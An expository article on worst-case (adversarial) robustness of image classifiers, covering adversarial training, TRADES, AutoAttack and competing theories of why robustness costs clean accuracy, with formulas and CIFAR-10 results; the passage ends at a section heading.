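# Worst-case robust classification without losing clean accuracy

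## Robust classification and its cost in accuracy

Worst-case robust classification is the area of machine learning concerned with classifiers that stay correct when someone alters their input slightly, in whatever way does the most damage. An image classifier that labels a photograph "ship" may label it "frog" after a change of a few percent in the pixel values, which a person would hardly notice. The main remedy is to train the classifier on images altered in this way. This works in part, but the resulting classifier usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images than one trained normally.

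Researchers disagree about why robust classification loses accuracy on clean inputs. Some attribute the loss to the task itself. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue that it may stem from the way the field defines robustness, and they propose another definition.

### Label probabilities and the best possible classifier

For an input $x$, a neural network classifier computes one score per label and converts the scores into probabilities $p_\theta(y|x)$ that sum to one. Here $y$ is a label and $\theta$ is the network's weights. The classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most of the figures below, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, so a CIFAR-10 classifier outputs ten probabilities.

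Labels can be uncertain. Suppose a blurred picture shows a cat in 70% of cases and a dog in 30%. The label distribution $p_d(y|x)$, the true probability of each label given the input, is then 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. The Bayes classifier always outputs the most probable label under $p_d(y|x)$. For the blurred picture it outputs "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time, and no other classifier does better. The Bayes classifier therefore has the highest possible clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right.

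Nobody can write down $p_d(y|x)$ for real photographs. A dataset normally has one label per image, which is a single draw from this distribution, and no labels for the slightly altered images that lie between the photographs.

Training means adjusting $\theta$ to lower a loss. A plain count of mistakes makes a poor loss, because it jumps between 0 and 1 and gives no direction in which to move the weights. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable quantity that stands in for the count. Two of them recur here, both comparing a target distribution $P$ with an output distribution $Q$:

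- Cross-entropy is $-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y)$. When the target is a single known label, it reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that label.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is $\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$. It is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are identical.

Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ by the entropy of $P$, which does not depend on the weights, so minimising one in ordinary training also minimises the other. Pang and colleagues call the expected KL divergence between $p_d(y|x)$ and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the standard error. It is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones everywhere, and such a model gives the same answers as the Bayes classifier.

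### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

An adversarial example is a misclassified input that lies close to a correctly classified one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this formally for a classifier with scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$ that assigns $x$ its correct class $c$. A valid input $z$ is an adversarial example if its distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$ and its highest score $g_k(z)$ belongs to a class other than $c$.

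The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every input that the adversary may substitute for $x$. Most work measures distance by the largest change in any single coordinate (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), which gives

$$B(x)=\{x' : \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\}.$$

The usual size for CIFAR-10 is $\epsilon = 8/255$. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the adversary may raise or lower each number independently by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such numbers. Even counting only whole steps, $B(x)$ holds up to $17^{3072}$ images, far too many to check one by one.

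The allowed perturbation has to be small for the problem to make sense. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an adversary who may move every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can be robust to that. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that the usual thresholds are meant to keep the true label the same throughout $B(x)$. Much of the later dispute is about whether they do, and about what exactly has to stay the same.

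### Preparing for the worst case

The designer of a classifier does not know which member of $B(x)$ will arrive and has no probabilities to assign to them. Random noise is easier to handle because the designer can average over it. A classifier that fails on one point in a million within each $B(x)$ has almost perfect average accuracy under noise, but zero accuracy against an adversary who can find that point.

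The worst-case approach judges each choice of weights by the largest loss that any member of $B(x)$ can produce, and then looks for the weights that make this largest loss, averaged over inputs, as small as possible. The idea of minimising a maximum risk goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked it out for statistical decisions in the 1940s. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective for neural networks as

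$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is typically cross-entropy and the expectation runs over labelled examples. Pang and colleagues restate the quantity inside the minimisation with KL divergence, and it is this form of the standard robust error that the argument over definitions concerns:

$$R_{\text{Madry}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_d(x)}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

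It has four parts, and one can change each of them separately:

- The target is $p_d(y|x)$, the label distribution at the original input $x$.
- The set is $B(x)$, which fixes what the adversary may do.
- The maximum picks out the single worst point of the set, however rare that point is.
- The loss, here KL divergence, measures how far the output at the worst point lies from the target.

The formula compares the model's output at the altered point $x'$ with the target at the original point $x$. The error is therefore zero only if the model outputs $p_d(y|x)$ at every point $x'$ in $B(x)$.

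The two formulas are similar but not identical. In Mądry and colleagues' version, the adversary sees which label was drawn and picks the worst $x'$ for that label. In the KL version, the adversary picks one $x'$ for the whole distribution. Pang and colleagues argue that gradient-based training updates the weights in the same direction either way, and they treat the two as one objective. This equivalence is exact when each input has only one possible label. It is approximate for the blurred cat-or-dog picture because, with two labels, a point that lowers the probability of "cat" raises that of "dog", so the worst points for the two labels differ unless the output is constant across $B(x)$.

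Researchers test classifiers by measuring robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation in $B(x)$, or in practice under every perturbation tried.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises the standard robust error by alternating between attacking the current network and updating its weights. In Mądry and colleagues' version, one round works as follows.

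1. Take a batch of training images with their labels, and move each image to a random starting point inside its $B(x)$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result leaves $B(x)$, project it back to the nearest point inside. In symbols, $x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$, where $\Pi_{B(x)}$ is the projection.
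4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered images, and change the weights so as to lower the loss there.

The inner loop increases the loss, so it is projected gradient ascent. Researchers call it projected gradient descent (PGD) because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

The outer step relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst point is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss if the function is smooth enough. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found experimental evidence that the method still works. The worst-case loss fell steadily during training. When they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images,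 the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that gradient methods rarely find anything much worse than what PGD finds, although Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

On CIFAR-10, their network, trained against a seven-step PGD attack with step size 2 and $\epsilon$ of 8 on the 0–255 scale, reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture trained on unaltered images reached 95.2% clean accuracy. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every image.

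Each attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, and adversarial training commonly takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. Training with single-step attacks requires less computation but can fail badly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which robust accuracy against PGD drops to nearly zero within a few epochs while accuracy against the single-step attack used in training rises sharply. The paper still starts from the min-max objective of 2017 and treats the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as known.

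### TRADES and the weight beta

The standard objective trains only on altered images and has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, added one. They start from an identity: the share of inputs on which a classifier fails under attack equals the share it misclassifies already, plus the share it classifies correctly but which lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed clean accuracy. Their method, TRADES, gives each share its own term:

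$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x),y\big)+\beta\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second penalizes the largest change in the model's output within $B(x)$. The penalty does not use labels, so that part of the training can use unlabelled images. The attack has to start slightly away from $x$, because at $x$ the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

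The weight $\beta$ (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$) sets the exchange rate. At $\beta=0$ the method is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows without limit, a model that gives the same output for every image becomes the cheapest solution. In between, Zhang and colleagues measured the following for a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, using a 20-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=0.031$, which is almost exactly 8/255:

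| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As $\beta$ increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of $\beta$ (with $\epsilon=0.1$), so the loss evidently depends on the data as well as on the method.

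### Surviving attacks and being certified

Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of useful size. The problem is NP-hard for the usual perturbation sets, even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound, since each adversarial example it finds proves a failure, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Certification gives a lower bound, often a loose one, by proving that no point of $B(x)$ changes the classifier's answer.

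A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, sometimes for trivial reasons. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that its probabilities rounded to 0 and 1. The cross-entropy gradient then rounded to zero at almost every pixel, which left PGD with almost no gradient to use. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it made the attack work.

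To make such accidents less likely, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on cross-entropy;
- the same method run on a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

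AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Across more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the figure was lower by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is proposed as a minimum test for new defences, with no claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

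RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, fixes the datasets and perturbation sizes so that results are comparable. It excludes classifiers that make gradient attacks fail without becoming more robust, such as those with random components or gradients that are zero almost everywhere. It also records any outside attack that lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does. One CIFAR-10 entry has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 73.10% under an attack adapted to the model.

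### The size of the cost

In their slides for the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Pang and colleagues wrote that, compared with standard training, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy from about 95% to about 85% and raises robust accuracy from about 0% to about 50%. The adversarial training figures are close to their own measurements on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where a ResNet-18 trained with Mądry and colleagues' method averaged 82.46% clean accuracy and 48.39% accuracy under AutoAttack.

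Larger networks and extra training data have since narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but not closed it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best standard model.

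## Arguments that the cost is unavoidable

Whether the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable depends on its cause. If clean and robust accuracy conflict because of the data themselves, no classifier can maximise both, whatever the training method. If the cause is too little data, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. If the loss comes from the network or its training, a better architecture or algorithm should remove it. Most of the theory uses the standard definition of robust accuracy, under which the original input's label stays correct throughout $B(x)$.

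### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which they could prove a conflict. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d+1$ numbers, or features:

- The strong feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise.
- The weak features $x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

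With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.03$, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy. A single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

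Now let an adversary change every feature by up to $\epsilon=2\eta=0.06$. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $\eta y-2\eta y=-\eta y$ and leaves its variance alone:

$$x_i\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)\quad\Rightarrow\quad x_i-2\eta y\sim\mathcal N(-\eta y,1).$$

The weak features have this same distribution when the label is $-y$. The classifier that averages them has 99.9% clean accuracy but only 0.1% robust accuracy. The strong feature keeps its sign, because reversing it takes a change of more than 1.

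The same idea limits every classifier. Let $A$ be the error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature agrees with the label, and $B$ the error rate on those whose strong feature disagrees with it. The clean error is then $pA+(1-p)B$. Suppose the adversary shifts the weak features of an input with label $y$ whose strong feature is correct. The result looks like an unaltered input with label $-y$ and a wrong strong feature, and the classifier outputs $y$ only if it makes a mistake on such inputs, which happens with probability $B$. If the strong feature was wrong to begin with, the attacked input looks like an ordinary input with label $-y$, and the classifier outputs $y$ with probability $A$. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and $p\ge 1/2$, it follows that

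$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\; pB+(1-p)A\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big(pA+(1-p)B\big)\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy ($\delta=0.01$) can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and the classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it. Compared with that classifier, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has robust accuracy at least 76 points lower.

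The proof holds for any model, training method and number of examples. Even the Bayes classifier is not robust here. But the result depends on counting $y$ as the correct answer after the shift, and under other definitions of robustness, the same construction leads to a different conclusion.

Bunzel cites this work as showing that the trade-off is inherent. The theorem shows this for one artificial distribution, and the evidence from photographs is less direct. On CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57% and raised robust accuracy against PGD from zero to 41.93%. When half of each training batch was unaltered images, clean accuracy rose to 84.72% but robust accuracy fell to 37.56%. Either an inherent trade-off or a shortage of training data would produce figures like these.

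Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that the conflict cannot lie in the photographs, because researchers choose perturbations that people cannot see, and so people classify the photographs both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than networks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore, and a network that had to give up those features would lose the extra accuracy. The human example therefore shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but it leaves open whether one can also keep the last few points of accuracy.

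### Gaussian classes and class imbalance

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes that follow normal distributions with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and unit variance. The first class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data. The adversary may move an input by a straight-line ($\ell_2$) distance of up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$.

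They proved that a linear classifier is optimal against this adversary. For a linear classifier the worst perturbation pushes each input straight towards the other class, so the robust problem is the same as an ordinary one in which both means lie $\epsilon$ closer to the middle. In one dimension the classifier compares $x$ with a threshold $t$ and predicts the first class above it. The best thresholds for clean and for robust accuracy are

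$$t_{\text{clean}}=\frac{1}{2\mu}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},\qquad t_{\text{robust}}=\frac{1}{2(\mu-\epsilon)}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

With equally large classes the logarithm is zero and the thresholds coincide. The Bayes classifier is then also the most robust one, and there is no trade-off. With unequal classes the thresholds differ, so no classifier is best at both. For $\mu=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and a rare class with $\pi=0.2$, the formulas give:

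| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy on the rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (best clean) | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| 1.39 (best robust) | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

The robust threshold moves towards the rare class because the common class has more inputs near the boundary to protect. Overall clean accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but accuracy on the rare class falls by 27. Dobriban and colleagues show that, with three classes in a row making up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, a classifier that never predicts the middle class can be more robust than the Bayes classifier.

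The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally large, so imbalance cannot explain the loss of clean accuracy there. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) found that clean and robust accuracy conflict even for balanced Gaussian classes when the adversary is limited in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, as it usually is on CIFAR-10. If the coordinates vary independently with unit variance, the adversary shrinks the mean of every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$, which removes a larger share of the small means than of the large ones. With means of 1.5 and 0.5, the Bayes classifier weights the two coordinates 3 to 1 and has 94.3% clean accuracy. At $\epsilon=0.25$, the optimal robust classifier weights them 1.25 to 0.25, or 5 to 1, and has 94.2%. At $\epsilon=0.5$, it gives the second coordinate no weight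 and has 93.3%. The conflict disappears only if all the informative means are equally large, which Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider unimaginable in practice.

They also showed that the loss of clean accuracy is at most of order $\epsilon^2$ for small $\epsilon$, and that it shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. They conclude that near-perfect robust classifiers are possible in theory, although practical algorithms rarely come close. The Gaussian conflict therefore looks too small to explain a ten-point loss, but the factor in front of $\epsilon^2$ can grow with the number of coordinates, so the formula does not settle whether this holds for images with 3,072 coordinates.

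*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, with unlimited training data, the excess clean error is a positive constant for every $\epsilon>0$, except in one special case. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) builds on an earlier result that the optimal robust classifier approaches a Bayes classifier as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. If there are several Bayes classifiers, it approaches the one with the shortest decision boundary. The two results are compatible because the excess error can be positive at every $\epsilon$ and still shrink as $\epsilon$ does.

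### Too little data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, designed a problem in which the same function is the best predictor with or without an adversary, and found that adversarial training still hurt performance on clean inputs. The task is to predict a number from a position $x$ on a line. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie a small distance $\epsilon$ to either side of one. The target is the nearest whole number plus some noise, so the true function is a staircase that is flat around each whole number.

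With 40 training examples, ordinary training finds a straight line. The line passes through all the whole-number points, including those missing from the training set, so its average error is low. Robust training also requires the prediction to stay flat around each training point, so it produces a staircase. A staircase is the right kind of function, but learning it takes an example for every step, and its error is high where examples are missing. With 25,000 examples, every step is present and robust training has the lower error. With unlimited data, both methods reach the same function.

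The loss function in this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, and optimisation does not explain the drop in clean accuracy. Training on random perturbations instead of worst-case ones caused a similar drop. If the true function is flat everywhere, the effect reverses and robust training does better at every sample size, because the simplest function is already as flat as robust training requires.

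Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a version with cubic splines, smooth curves that bend as little as the data allow. Ordinary training again produces a straight line. Adding correctly labelled perturbations around the most common inputs forces the curve to take small flat steps there, and the least-bent curve that fits these steps is far from the true function at the rare inputs.

A linear model with three weights shows how adding correctly labeled data can increase error on unaltered inputs. Suppose the true weights are $(1,0,1)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with target 1. Many weight vectors fit this example, and the training method picks the shortest, $(0,0,1)$. Now add a perturbed input $(1,1,0)$, whose true target is also 1. The shortest vector that fits both examples is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the second weight,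 which was correct, is now off by ½. If inputs have variance 1 along the first direction and 10 along the second, the mean squared error on unaltered inputs rises from 1 to $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot10=2.75$. The error disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

It is harder to tell whether the same thing happens with photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training narrowed as the subsets grew. They extrapolate that more data would close the gap, which was still several points on the full dataset. The results for MNIST conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small training sets and hurt it on large ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it helped on small sets and made no difference on large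 ones, and they attribute the disagreement to how they initialised the network.

High robust accuracy can require more training data than high clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates a 2018 theorem by Schmidt and colleagues about two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. A single labelled example can be enough for high clean accuracy, while high robust accuracy takes about $\sqrt d/\log d$ times as many examples. Much of the extra data can be unlabelled.

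### Robust self-training

If scarce data cause the loss, cheap extra data should reduce it. Robust self-training uses images without labels, in two steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images, and let it assign a label to each unlabelled image.
2. Train a second network on both sets, with a loss on the unaltered images and a robust loss on their perturbed versions.

The first network is accurate on clean inputs, so training on its labels keeps the second network close to the first across the whole range of inputs. In the staircase example, the straight line supplies nearly correct values for the missing steps. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training has no more error on clean inputs than ordinary training, and no more error under attack than on clean inputs.

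The CIFAR-10 experiment used a WideResNet-28-10, which is larger than the ResNet-18, and 500,000 unlabelled images from a large web collection. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack with $\epsilon=8/255$.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
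| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training, with adversarial training as its robust loss, gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy and 12.7 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. The extra images removed part of the loss of clean accuracy, so a fixed conflict in the data cannot explain that part. But ordinary training also gains from the extra images, so the fair comparison is with ordinary self-training, which reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points more than robust self-training. For smaller $\epsilon$, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training without the extra images, at every size of labelled training set.

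Part of the data requirement may come from demanding a guarantee at every point of $B(x)$. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers that are allowed to fail on a small share of the perturbations. For some problem classes, these classifiers need no more examples than ordinary learning and lose almost no clean accuracy, however small that share is.

### Limited models and optimisation

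A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist, but a given model may be unable to represent it. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute this explanation to Nakkiran (2019). *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* quotes a bound of this type for a rigid family of models, under which the robust error plus a power of the clean error is at least 1. The robust error must therefore approach 100% as the clean error approaches zero.

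Large networks do not look limited in this way. In 2019 experiments by Raghunathan and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy on its training images, both unaltered and under attack. It was much less accurate on test images, especially under attack. The network can evidently represent a function that is robust around the 50,000 training images, and the optimiser can find one. A function that is also robust around new images might still need a larger network, so the results weaken this explanation but do not rule it out.

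### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image data do not contain the conflict at all. They computed the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distances were well above $2\epsilon$, the least that keeps two perturbation sets from overlapping:

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual $\epsilon$ |
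|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in some colour value, and the adversary may change each value by at most 8. Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

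If points of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered input has distance 0 to its own class and at least $2r$ to every other. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so the input's own class stays nearest. The classifier therefore makes no mistakes on clean inputs or on inputs perturbed by less than $r$. Its scores are the distances divided by $r$, and they are locally smooth because they change by at most $1/r$ per unit of movement.

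Yang and colleagues cite the separation between image classes in reply to Tsipras and colleagues, whose model has overlapping classes because normal distributions extend without limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. The bound from that model also requires a perturbation as large as the distance between the class means, while the measured distances between images of different classes are several times $\epsilon$. Dobriban and colleagues answer that truncating Gaussian classes until they are separated would produce a large test error.

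The theorem is about all inputs that could occur, but the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that near-identical images of different classes must be rare if none appear in the test sets. But distances between samples are a weak test when inputs have thousands of coordinates, because two random inputs nearly always differ a lot in at least one of them. In 50,000 draws from the construction with the strong and weak features, with $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, practically every pair from different classes would differ by more than 4 in some feature, against an $\epsilon$ of 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off has been proven for that distribution.

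Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, offer a different reason to expect little conflict. Images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixel values. Published estimates are about 35 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values per image, and about 14 for MNIST, which has 784. If each underlying factor affects many pixels, a small change to the pixels can imitate only a tiny change in the factors. For two families of such data, they proved that the Bayes classifier also becomes optimal against the adversary as the number of pixels grows, provided that every factor affects the pixels strongly enough. The argument concerns the distribution, so it avoids the weakness of measured distances, but it relies on simple models of how factors produce pixels.

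Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of examples. The nearest-member classifier requires the location of every possible member of each class, but a training set contains only some of them. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) examines separated classes whose spread is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. In this setting, the number of examples needed for clean accuracy does not depend on the dimension. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite the paper as showing that robust learning takes more examples even when the classes are separated.

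Yang and colleagues' networks had the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.031$ made the network about 16 times smoother than ordinary training did, by their measure of how fast its output changes near an image. Its clean accuracy was 99.8% on the training images but 83.5% on the test images, and its robust accuracy against a 10-step PGD attack was 50 points lower on the test images. For TRADES with $\beta=6$, dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test robust accuracy from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Test robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but test clean accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 84.7%, nine points below the 93.8% that ordinary training reached.

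## When the correct label changes within the perturbation set

The standard robust error treats the label of $x$ as correct at every point of $B(x)$, which can be false near the border between two classes. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) give an extreme case in which the data consist of two inputs closer together than the perturbation size, one always labeled 0 and the other always labeled 1. A classifier that labels both correctly has no clean error, but its standard robust error is 100%, because the adversary can move each input onto the other. A classifier that outputs 0 everywhere mislabels half the data, yet its standard robust error is only 50%.

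Several researchers have proposed definitions of robustness that let a classifier change its output where the correct label changes. Any such definition has to specify a reference labeller, which is the person, rule or distribution that decides the correct label at a perturbed point. Different reference labellers can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier.

### Robustness relative to a reference labeller

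Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, write the reference labeller into the definition. They consider two classes, a classifier $f$ and a reference labeller $g$, which for images could be human vision. A perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ is adversarial for $f$ only if all of the following hold:

- $f(x)=g(x)$, so the classifier agrees with the reference before the perturbation;
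- $g(x+\delta)=g(x)$, so the reference keeps its label;
- $f(x+\delta)\neq g(x)$, so the classifier changes its own.

The adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;g(x+\delta)=g(x)}\mathbb 1[f(x+\delta)\ne g(x)]-\mathbb 1[f(x)\ne g(x)]\Big].$$

The subtracted term excludes inputs on which $f$ and $g$ disagree before any perturbation, since those are ordinary errors. Training minimises $R(f)+\lambda R_{\text{adv}}(f)$, where $R$ is the clean error and $\lambda\ge 0$ is a weight.

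Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that $g$ is a Bayes classifier and that $f$ may be any function. Every minimiser of the combined objective is then a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. This is because $g$ has the lowest possible clean error, and its adversarial risk is zero, since the adversary may only use points where $g$ keeps its label. The theorem also holds for the logistic loss, a common surrogate loss, provided that the probability of the more likely label exceeds one half by some fixed margin.

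Much of this result follows from the definition. Robustness is measured by agreement with a reference labeller, and any labeller agrees with itself, so the reference is always perfectly robust. If the reference is also the most accurate classifier, the same classifier is best on both accuracy and robustness. The choice of reference still has to be justified. Suggala and colleagues argue that in many tasks people both supply the labels and judge the robustness, so one can treat the human as the Bayes classifier.

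If the reference is not Bayes-optimal, the trade-off returns. Minimising the clean error moves the solution towards the Bayes classifier, and minimising the adversarial risk moves it towards the reference. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input at $x$ has label 1 with probability $x$. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 above 0.5 and has a clean error of 25%. Suppose the reference outputs 1 above 0.4, so its clean error is 26%. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the adversary can move any input between 0.5 and 0.55 to just below 0.5, where the reference still outputs 1 but the Bayes classifier outputs 0. The Bayes classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of 5%, and the combined objective is $0.25+0.05\lambda$ for the Bayes classifier and 0.26 for the reference. When $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2, the reference has the lower objective despite its higher clean error.

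### When the standard definition is harmless

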